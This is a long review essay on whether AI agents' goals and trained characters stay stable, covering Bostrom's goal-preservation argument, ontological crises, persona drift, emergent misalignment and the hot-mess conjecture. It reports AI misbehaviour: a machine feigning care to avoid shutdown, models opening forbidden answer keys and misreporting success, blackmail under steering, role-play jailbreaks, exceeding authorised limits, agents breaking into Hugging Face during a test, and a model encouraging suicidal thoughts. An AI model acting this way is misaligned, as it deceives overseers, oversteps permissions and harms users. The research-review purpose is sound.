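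*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes a similar choice. A woman is offered an implant that would give her constant ecstasy, with breaks long enough to look after her body. If she judges the offer by her present goal of seeing her sons through school, she will refuse, because the implant would make her stop caring about their exams. If she wants the most pleasure over her future, she will accept. She could be equally intelligent either way, so whether an agent judges a change by its present goals depends on how it makes decisions and doesn't follow from its intelligence.

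### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals and treat it accordingly. A trader that nobody trusts might make itself value keeping promises for their own sake, and let its customers check that it does.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it wants to please or annoy them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion.
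- Part of its goal costs more to store than it is worth. A robot that will spend its whole working life on a North Sea oil rig might delete its preferences about camels.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine a paperclip machine in the first of these situations. It realises that others will fear an agent that doesn't care about them, so it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. Then it reads that a dangerous machine might pretend to care about people until it was too strong for them to switch off. It sees that its programmers may suspect it of this, so the change will reassure them only if they can check it.

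In these cases, the agent's present goals still favour the change, so someone who knew those goals and the agent's situation might predict it. The change can also persist when it no longer serves the goals that led to it. Once the trader values keeping its promises for their own sake, it will keep them even when it could profit from breaking one without anyone finding out.

People sometimes knowingly accept a change in their goals. A couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it arrives. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become people who care about someone in that way, or that they may want the experience of being parents and accept that their goals will change with it. He thinks people also let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what they are.

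### Can it be rational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a man wants to row across the Atlantic. As long as he wants this, he ought to train and find a boat. If he stops wanting it on his fiftieth birthday, he isn't being instrumentally irrational, because he no longer has a goal whose means he is failing to take. To criticise him for giving up the goal, we would need a reason to think that rowing the Atlantic was worth doing, which is a question about ends rather than means.

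They seem right about what rationality requires, but Bostrom can still make his prediction about some machines. A machine built to choose whichever option leads to the most paperclips will give a low score to giving up this goal, so it will reject that option even if choosing it would not have been irrational. The timing problem matters more for agents like the rower, who can lose interest in a goal without calculating whether losing interest would help achieve it.

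The timing problem also makes Gandhi a less convincing example. In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan says that an agent who believes an act is wrong might have a reason not to become someone who would do it. But Bostrom's convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism, so its defenders can't rely on that reason. Gandhi presumably refuses the pill partly because he thinks murder is wrong, whereas a machine that wants paperclips needn't think a world with fewer of them is wrong.

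### Totschnig's objection

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, disputes the assumption that an agent's final goals are separate from its beliefs about the world. Totschnig thinks an AGI could have autonomy in the sense philosophers usually mean, the ability to decide its own aims. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense when they call a self-driving car autonomous because it can decide how to reach its destination without human help.

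He considers two simpler objections to the argument for fixed goals and finds neither decisive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, so machines might too. Defenders reply, as Häggström does, that people are muddled and never had a settled final goal. The second is that reconsidering one's aims seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders reply that it may be a mark only of human intelligence.

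Totschnig's own objection starts with what a goal means. A paperclip maximiser has to decide what counts as a paperclip. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the machine has to decide whether a paperclip-shaped object is still a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. If the answer is no, the machine has a reason to stop well before converting the universe.

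Its makers could instead specify an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig thinks even this leaves room for reinterpretation, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone today found an eighteenth-century instruction to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. They could take the instruction literally and conclude that nobody can carry it out, or try to work out what its author would have wanted if he had known about oxygen.

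New knowledge can change how an agent understands its goal, but the change may be small. A better theory of light might change how scientists define a metre without making a practical difference to a paperclip factory. A goal such as serving humanity leaves far more room for interpretation than making paperclips does. Totschnig accepts that this part of his case depends on a speculative judgement about how much an agent's understanding would change.

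Totschnig considers the second part of his objection incontrovertible. He argues that an AGI would understand what goals are and that a goal has force only because it serves some value. It would therefore adopt only goals that were valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from an agent's own will, but Totschnig expects an AGI to change its original goal whichever view is right. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip machine, but also can't hope for a superhuman servant that stays under our control.

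This resembles Deutsch's claim that aims are as open to criticism as other ideas, and it has a similar weakness. A final goal doesn't have to serve any further value. The woman who plays the piano alone in the evening, for example, doesn't need a theory of value to keep wanting to play. A machine might understand everything people say about values and still treat the number of paperclips as the value its other goals serve. Even if it did revise its goal, the new one might be just as bad for people.

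### How programs represent goals and values

The computer scientist Louise Dennis commented on Totschnig's paper in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), published in the same journal. She agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligent machine with a completely rigid idea of a paperclip, but isn't convinced that this shows such a machine couldn't exist. She also points out that programs can represent goals in different ways. The argument for fixed goals usually assumes a machine that maximises a utility function. In other programs, a goal is a description of a state of the world, which the program either achieves or doesn't. Such a program might aim for enough paperclips and turn to something else once it had them.

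Programmers could also represent values in different ways, such as with a higher function that selects which function guides the machine at any given time. If the higher function measures the good of humanity, the machine might maximise paperclips until people have enough of them, then switch to another product. Dennis expects Totschnig to object that the highest function is still a fixed final goal. She replies that most people would probably call such a machine autonomous anyway, because it would take up and drop projects so flexibly.

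In another design, values are rules that restrict how a program pursues its goals. Dennis gives the example of an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a target under the laws of war. Such programs generally use values only to limit their choices, but she sees no reason in principle why they couldn't also use them to set themselves new goals. If engineers could specify human values accurately and make them permanent, a machine might choose its own goals and still be friendly. Its makers couldn't guarantee that it would be friendly if it discovered its values for itself, as Totschnig expects.

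These designs make it hard for an observer to tell whether a final goal has changed. If a machine stops making paperclips and starts making bandages, it may have given up its final goal, or it may have been trying to help people all along. To find out, the observer would have to look inside the program or learn why the machine switched.

### Protecting souls that don't exist

A discovery can also leave an agent with a goal that no longer makes sense. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines programmers telling an AI to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. The AI begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that souls do not exist.

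de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it works. If the agent replaces that model, a goal that it understood in terms of the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one. In de Blanc's example, an agent trained in classical physics has the goal of maintaining a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms at all.

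De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model, and tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places.

A program searches for the translation that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about where each step leads and what the agent will see. For every new place, the translation gives the probability that it corresponds to each of the old ones. The value of a new place is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

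*U*(new place) = Σ *P*(old place | new place) × *U*(old place)

In the best translation the program found, the two ends of the new five-place corridor correspond to the ends of the old four-place one. The second place corresponds to the old second, the fourth to the old third, and the middle one is split about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1, all the other places have a value of 0, and the agent should walk to the right-hand end. If its goal had been to stand in the third place of the old corridor, the same translation would give the fourth place of the new one a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

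The answer agrees with common sense, but de Blanc says the method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models. The example is also easy because the longer corridor still has a right-hand end. A scientific account of human beings may contain nothing that corresponds so neatly to a soul. Tegmark's AI then has at least four options:

- It could conclude that it can't achieve its goal. No action would then be any better than another, so it might stop or do something arbitrary.
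- It could protect whatever most resembles a soul. If it decided that this was consciousness, it might start protecting animals as well as people. If it decided that it was a person's character, it might work on preventing dementia.
- It could try to do what its programmers would have wanted if they had known that there are no souls. Some of them might have wanted people to be kind, and others might have wanted them to go to church.
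- It could act on the small chance that it is mistaken. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that there are no souls. If there are none, all its actions are equally useless, so only the other 0.1% can affect which action has the highest expected utility. It would go on filling churches much as before.

An observer can't predict from goal-content integrity which of these the AI will choose. Gandhi's present values give him a reason to reject the pill, but a goal that concerns only souls gives the AI no reason to protect consciousness rather than character. The observer would have to know how the AI deals with goals that have lost their meaning. The fourth option also shows that an agent can change its beliefs enormously without changing what it does.

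Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the world, not the readings. An agent that cared only about the readings might tamper with its sensors instead of doing its job.

Tegmark thinks that the only goals sure to remain well defined as a machine becomes more intelligent are those expressed in physical quantities such as energy, and that we have no reason to believe any such goal would guarantee human survival. He may be right if we demand certainty, but many ordinary goals survive big changes in theory. For example, people still wanted warm bedrooms after physicists discovered quantum mechanics.

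### When means become ends

Religious people can face the same problem as Tegmark's AI. A woman who has helped the poor because she wanted to go to heaven may lose her faith and still carry on helping them. She may say that it is the decent thing to do. Herd and colleagues suggest that helping the poor became rewarding in itself because she had long associated it with her more central goal of going to heaven.

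The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks the same thing will happen in any truly intelligent machine. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he distinguishes *original* goals, which a system receives from its designers or from evolution, from *derived* goals, which it forms for itself. A system that wants A and believes B leads to A may start to pursue B. It then treats B as a goal in its own right and doesn't keep checking whether B still helps with A. Wang calls this *goal alienation*. For example, a man may take up running to protect his health and come to love it so much that he runs on an injured knee against his doctor's advice.

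Wang thinks goal alienation is inevitable because any real system has limited time, memory and knowledge, so it can't trace every goal back to its origin each time it acts. It may also have good reason to keep a derived goal after the original is gone, because it might serve other purposes later. He credits goal alienation with much of what people admire in one another, such as a love of music or of science for its own sake.

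Alienation seems likely in a system that works as Wang describes, but the claim that it is inevitable is too strong. A machine could review its most important derived goals once a month instead of checking every goal before every action. It would miss some alienated goals, but might catch the ones that mattered most.

Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, argues that an AGI should have several goals that restrict one another and change over time. He doesn't conclude that such a system would be uncontrollable. It would derive new goals from earlier goals and from beliefs it gets through experience, so its makers would have to pay attention to its education as well as its original goals. Anyone trying to predict its goals would also need to know about both.

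### Changes an agent chooses and changes it doesn't

Gandhi can refuse the pill because someone offers it to him, but the runner probably never decided to care more about running than about his health. Bostrom's argument is about changes that an agent can foresee and either accept or prevent, so it doesn't show that an agent's goals will stay the same while it learns. Wang's argument is about learning, and it doesn't show that an agent would ever choose to abandon a final goal. Both arguments could hold for the same agent, which might refuse every offer to rewrite its goals and still have different goals ten years later.

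Herd and colleagues distinguish two ways in which learning can change what an agent pursues. In *motivation drift*, its preferences change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In *representation drift*, a new understanding of the world changes how it applies its preferences, as when someone who cares about pets comes to think that cows are pets too. Totschnig's point about the meaning of goals concerns representation drift, which an agent might welcome as a better understanding of what it wanted all along. His point about validity, however, concerns choice, because he expects an AGI to judge its original goal and reject it. This directly contradicts Bostrom, but it relies on the doubtful claim that every goal needs support from a further value.

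An agent's actions can also change its goals in ways it did not choose. Dennis notes that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself, so no agent can foresee everything its actions will do, including how they will affect its goals. A painter may take a bank job to pay for her studio and find after five years that she no longer wants to paint. Dennis adds that programs with limited time may settle for a good enough option, and that others may prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected utility. Such programs might sometimes change their goals deliberately, even if their own models predict a lower expected utility.

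Tegmark suggests that an AI might find its programmed goal banal and get around it, as people get around natural selection by using contraceptives. But most people never had leaving descendants as their final goal, so they didn't give it up when they learned about evolution. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a machine may never acquire the goal its makers intended than that it will acquire the goal and later drop it.

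Goal-content integrity becomes relevant to learning again if an agent can foresee that its goals will drift. The painter might have kept her Saturdays free for painting if she had known how working at the bank would change her. A machine that knew its goals tended to drift could save a record of them and check its current goals against that record every month, or avoid experiences likely to change them.

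But these precautions can have drawbacks. Herd and colleagues argue that fixing a machine's goals permanently would prevent motivation drift but make representation drift more dangerous, because the machine couldn't use its growing intelligence to interpret those goals sensibly. Checking every thought against them might also make it too slow. If its makers instead let it acquire new values by association, as people do, it might cope better with new ideas, but its preferences would drift and it might want something like the ecstasy implant.

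*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving a self-modifying machine metagoals, which are goals about its own goals. Some of these metagoals would keep the machine's goals stable, and others would let them change at a controlled pace. If the second kind worked, an observer would have to check the machine's goals regularly but could rely on each check for a while.

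Greater intelligence could make an agent's goals either more or less stable. It would help the agent notice and prevent changes in its goals, if it wanted to. But a more intelligent agent would probably also learn more and revise its picture of the world more often, which would give its goals more chances to change.

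## Whether the character of trained AI systems holds steady

Unlike Gandhi, who can refuse the pill, a language model has little control over how its developer trains it. That training produces its *character*, the traits and values it shows by default across conversations and tasks, and anyone who can adjust the model's settings can train it again. So someone who knows what a model is usually like also needs to know how easily its character changes.

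### How a developer gives a model a character

A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and developers then train it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this training may use example conversations, rewards for the kinds of reply that people prefer, and a written set of principles. A developer or customer can also add a *system prompt*, instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts, for example to act as a patient maths tutor.

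Lu and colleagues studied the assistant's character by having three open models play 275 roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They recorded the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it produces each word. In all three models, the activations varied mainly along a scale from characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the professional end. They call the line from the average role to the assistant the Assistant Axis, and a model's position on it shows how far the model has moved from its default character.

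They also took two models that had only learned to predict text and pushed their activations towards the assistant end. When these models completed "My job is to", they described supportive and professional work more often and religious work less often. Developers therefore seem to build the assistant mostly out of helpful human types that the model already learned from text, which fits the persona selection model.

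The result may be a loosely defined character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never define the assistant coherently, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text and from examples of many different assistants. If this argument is right, the character should be least reliable where developers gave the model the least guidance. It could change with the situation, over a long session, or through further training.

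### When the situation changes

Researchers can test whether a model's character depends on the situation by giving it the same personality questionnaire twice with a trivial change. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites evidence that details such as the labels on the answer options can make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. A model's personality profile can also depend on whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers.

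Some models are more stable than others. *CAPE* (2025) changed the order of the questions and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept much the same profile, as people do, while the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted a lot. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters or real people in conversations on different topics. The values the models expressed were less stable across topics than people's values are, even though the comparison was skewed in the models' favour.

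These models are now old. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared newer ones with people who answered the same personality item twice in one questionnaire. People gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Among the models, Qwen did so only 54% of the time and Gemma 99%, and seven were more consistent than people were on average.

Repeating an answer doesn't show that a model has the trait, though. A third model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time but gave contradictory answers to opposing items about 21% of the time, like someone who agrees both that he is talkative and that he is quiet. A questionnaire also tests only how a model describes itself, not whether it behaves the same way in different situations.

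Telling a model to play a different character can change its behaviour a lot. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful question with a role likely to answer it, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The three models they tested gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts. Without the roles, the rate was 0.5% to 4.5%.

Once a user has given a model a new character, its default character is a poor guide to what it will do. This is true even if, as someone might object, the models were only acting. An actor can play a poisoner without giving the audience a working recipe, but the models were giving harmful advice to whoever asked.

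### Over a long session

In 2024 Li and colleagues had two copies of Llama-2-70B talk to each other and found that the model departed significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives their suggested explanation, which is that the system prompt comes at the beginning and later text outweighs it as the conversation grows.

This explanation applies to characters that a prompt gives a model. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested how long such characters last. They told seven models to play one of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and kept each conversation going for over 100 rounds. In some conversations the user asked about the character's life, and in others asked for help with ordinary tasks such as planning a trip to Lyon.

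The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faded more when the user asked for ordinary help. The models' scores on a personality test moved away from those of the assigned character and towards those of the same model with no assigned character. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, as they would by default. They still had access to their instructions, because the conversations were well within the length they could process.

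A model's description of itself may not show that its character is weakening. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters and described themselves at the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. Their descriptions hardly changed, but observers rated the most strongly marked characters as noticeably weaker by the eighteenth turn.

The default character seems to be more durable than an assigned one, since the models went back to it. But they can also move away from it. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three models, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default assistant character when they helped with coding or writing. They moved much further from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated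 user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*, but their analysis suggests that the models were mostly reacting to the user's latest message rather than drifting gradually. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. The user's messages depended in turn on the earlier conversation, so the conversation's length may still have mattered indirectly.

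#### Real working sessions

A day of programming can take far more than fifteen turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with the AI coding tools Claude Code and Codex, mostly on software. They picked 12 points in one session of 1,242 turns. At each point, they gave 23 models the session so far and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language was their favourite. For comparison, they asked each model the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

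After filler, a model typically replied that it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python and explain why. Another AI system scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it matched an assistant's usual manner. For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed.

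The change was often there at the first point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards, so it again looks more like an effect of the situation than of time. It also persisted when the coding tool replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work had a similar effect, so the models were probably reacting to being in the middle of real work rather than to anything in that session.

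The size of the effect is uncertain. On the main scoring system, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell by an average of 0.165 points across all 57 sessions. But when Ding and colleagues compared five scoring systems, some showed scores rising and others showed them falling, and the pooled change was about 1% of the scale. The five sets of results did agree on which models changed more.

The change also seems fairly minor. The models still identified themselves as AIs, and they may have become chattier without changing their values, just as a colleague can after a long day together. But the change caused some practical problems. When Ding and colleagues told models to reply with only one command, some Claude models added commentary after a real session, and several models from other companies wrote far more after a real session than after filler.

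#### After repeated failure

Repeated rejection can make a model more likely to misbehave. Jhaveri and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers up to seven times in a row, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key.

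In a separate set of conversations, the signs of frustration in the model's replies increased with each rejection and almost disappeared after one neutral question. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues in which pushing a model's activations towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Jhaveri and colleagues note that this did not change the model's goal or its understanding of the situation, so an observer who knew both would still have underestimated the risk of blackmail.

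### After further training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Only a minority of answers were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

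Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code didn't make models hostile, and neither did training on insecure code when the request presented it as educational. So the flaws in the code can't explain the result on their own. A programmer who slips a security hole into a stranger's website is a very different sort of person from a teacher who shows one to a class, and the training may have taught the model to write like that programmer.

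Jhaveri and colleagues describe a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to cheat on their training tasks and then also committed sabotage. When the researchers told the models that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other bad behaviour.

#### An evil character or a nearby topic?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on other kinds of bad answers had the same effect. They trained versions of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Versions trained on good advice did not make suggestions like these.

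They then looked for patterns in the activations that had become stronger after the bad training. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the hostile models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o hostile, and weakening it made the hostile versions behave better. When they used rewards to train a reasoning model to give wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. They concluded that narrow training brings out a villainous character the model could already play.

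Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before training a model on bad examples, they measured how close 822 questions were to those examples in the model's activations. After training, the model was most hostile on the questions closest to the examples. The correlation between distance and hostility averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that hostility always falls as distance grows. When they simply told a model to be evil, distance made no difference. They argue that the two cases should have looked alike if training had switched the model to an evil character.

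The form of the examples also mattered. Rewriting bad advice as code, or bad code as advice, cut the rate of hostile answers by about half on average, although the content was the same. Li and colleagues found that the pattern behind the hostility differed between datasets. When they identified the pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more hostile.

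Li and colleagues have good evidence against a complete switch of character, but a partial change could produce the same results, just as a boy who falls in with a rough crowd may swear mostly when the conversation sounds like theirs. Wang and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour directly by changing the activation pattern, and a correlation with distance doesn't explain that result.

#### How common and how lasting it is

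Most models resist this kind of training. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, with two training runs for each, and compared the results with training on secure code. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun.

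Only two of the 12 models became hostile in both runs, and three more did in one. Hostility tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code from the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the hostility by stopping training early, while keeping an average of 93% of the skill.

The hostility is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code on 200 harmless examples, which completely suppressed the hostility. It is reassuring that developers can restore a good character with so little training, but the result also shows how easily training can change a model's character.

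Even harmless training can make a model's character less steady. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4o answer a personality questionnaire as each of 100 assigned characters. A score for the robustness of its answers fell by 77% after training on insecure code and by 57% after training on secure code. A test for hostile answers alone would not have detected the change caused by the secure code.

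### Making a character steadier

Developers can also try to hold a model to its default character. Lu and colleagues did this with two of their models. Whenever a model's activations along the Assistant Axis fell below about the assistant's usual level, their program moved them back up. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, maths, emotional intelligence and following instructions.

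Ding and colleagues used a much simpler method. They inserted a short exchange stating that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. But it also raised scores for models that had barely changed, so it probably makes any model more careful rather than undoing a particular change.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried training Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct maths solutions, narrated in a calm or neutral tone, together with examples of finding and fixing a mistake. After the same history of seven rejections, the trained versions misbehaved 16 to 19 percentage points less often than the original. But they also behaved better after neutral conversations, so the training seems to have improved their behaviour in general without making them much less sensitive to failure.

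Training the model to have a joyful character made it less sensitive to failure. The extra misbehaviour after rejection shrank by 12.5 percentage points. But the joyful version caught about 25% of the errors researchers had planted in maths solutions, compared with about 41% for the original. It may be hard to make a model less sensitive to failure without making it worse at catching mistakes, although this result comes from a single training run on one model.

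### Are more capable models steadier?

Early results suggested that more capable models have steadier characters. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that the personality scores of Google's Flan-PaLM became more reliable as the model grew from 8 billion to 62 billion and then 540 billion parameters (its adjustable settings). A small model that can barely interpret a questionnaire will answer somewhat haphazardly, so greater ability probably helps at first.

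The pattern does not hold among stronger models. Ding and colleagues found that neither a model's maker nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how much its manner would change in a long session. In September 2026 they added some of the newest models. Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points, more than any of the original 23, while GPT-6 hardly changed and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Opus 5 is far more capable than Opus 4.1, which had barely changed.

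Narrow training affected larger models more easily. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how much worse it behaved after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The two open models that became hostile in both runs had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Perhaps larger models are better at inferring what sort of author would write the examples, and then answer other questions more like that author. But size isn't the only factor, since a version of the 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text became hostile in just one of its two runs.

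Jhaveri and colleagues still expect models to become steadier, because longer tasks involve more setbacks and a model that responds badly to them is less useful. But as with consistent preferences, that steadiness would partly reflect what developers had trained for. An agent's reasons to guard its own goals do little to keep its character steady here, since the models in these experiments had no chance to refuse the training.

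### Could developers foresee what a model will do?

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, but researchers have since become better at predicting parts of it. Li and colleagues used a model's activations before training to predict which questions would later draw the most hostile answers, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also predicted scores on individual questions in this way. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona pattern sometimes strengthened before their behavioural tests showed anything wrong.

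These methods work best for someone who already knows what to look for. Li and colleagues' method predicts where a model's hostility will be worst if it becomes hostile, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that most models don't become hostile. Until a model's behavior surprised its trainers, nobody had a reason to measure the distance between insecure code and questions about ruling the world.

Developers therefore rely heavily on testing. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI evidently hadn't managed to train the problem out, but found it before the public could use the model.

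Testing can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

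If METR is right, a change of character isn't needed to explain the incident. The agents may have been pursuing their usual sort of aim in a situation where nobody had observed them before. Someone who knew they were aiming for a good score could have predicted their interest in the scoring, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would break into another company to learn about it.

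Most tests start with a fresh copy of the model, but a model in use may have been failing at a task for hours. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore propose putting models through a series of successes or failures before testing how they behave. This would have caught the extra rule-breaking in Gemma, though developers can only test the histories they think of.

### Persistence and moral status

Whether a model's character lasts may also affect how people ought to treat it. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) lists traits that make an AI system a natural candidate for moral consideration, including a stable personality and goals that are consistent over time and across contexts. He writes that consistency over time is "partly constitutive of having preferences that matter". On this view, a model whose preferences change when its options are labelled with numbers instead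 of letters has a weak claim to have its wishes respected, because it is unclear what its wishes are. Shiller doesn't treat any one trait as necessary, and he considers only whether goals appear to last, not what underlies that appearance. Persistence also seems to matter more for some moral claims than for others. It makes little sense to promise to carry out someone's wishes if those wishes change every minute, but a minute of agony is bad for whoever feels it, even if nothing else about them lasts.

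## Whether the errors of more capable AI systems are consistent

A model's character can stay the same while its answers to the same question vary. An observer may want to know whether the wrong answers all contain the same mistake. It is easy to correct for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. If the scale instead reads too heavy on some mornings and too light on others, it may be right on average, but no single reading can be trusted.

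### The hot mess conjecture

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they change their aims and sabotage their own plans. He therefore questioned the assumption, common in warnings about AI, that a superintelligent machine would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person does.

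Sohl-Dickstein tested this conjecture with 14 people he knew, who all had or were studying for a doctorate. He didn't tell any of them the conjecture. Four of them together listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people, including one of the first four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. The other six ranked them all by coherence, judging, among other things, how well a single fixed set of goals could explain each one's behaviour.

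One group ranked living creatures, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot experiment with suggestive rather than definitive results.

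The survey measured opinions, and people may find it harder to understand what a more intelligent creature is doing. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of a crow's actions. His question also combined having a single goal with not undermining one's own efforts, so a supermarket chain that also sells insurance might seem less coherent than a village bakery even if it ran every department well.

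Even if the conjecture is true, a less coherent machine could achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein estimates an agent's effectiveness by multiplying its total ability by the fraction of that ability it uses coherently. A machine with 10 units of ability that uses 90% of them coherently would score 9, while one with 100 units that uses half would score 50.

The survey covered AI models from 2023 or earlier, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest. But in a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his conjecture in terms of bias and variance, which researchers can measure without relying on people's opinions.

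### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both in language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave a model the same task many times and compared its results with the right one. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. *Variance* is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

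error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a system's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts at the same task, calculated as the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the system makes the same error every time and 1 if all its error comes from this variation.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0, and three systems answer it many times.

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
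|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
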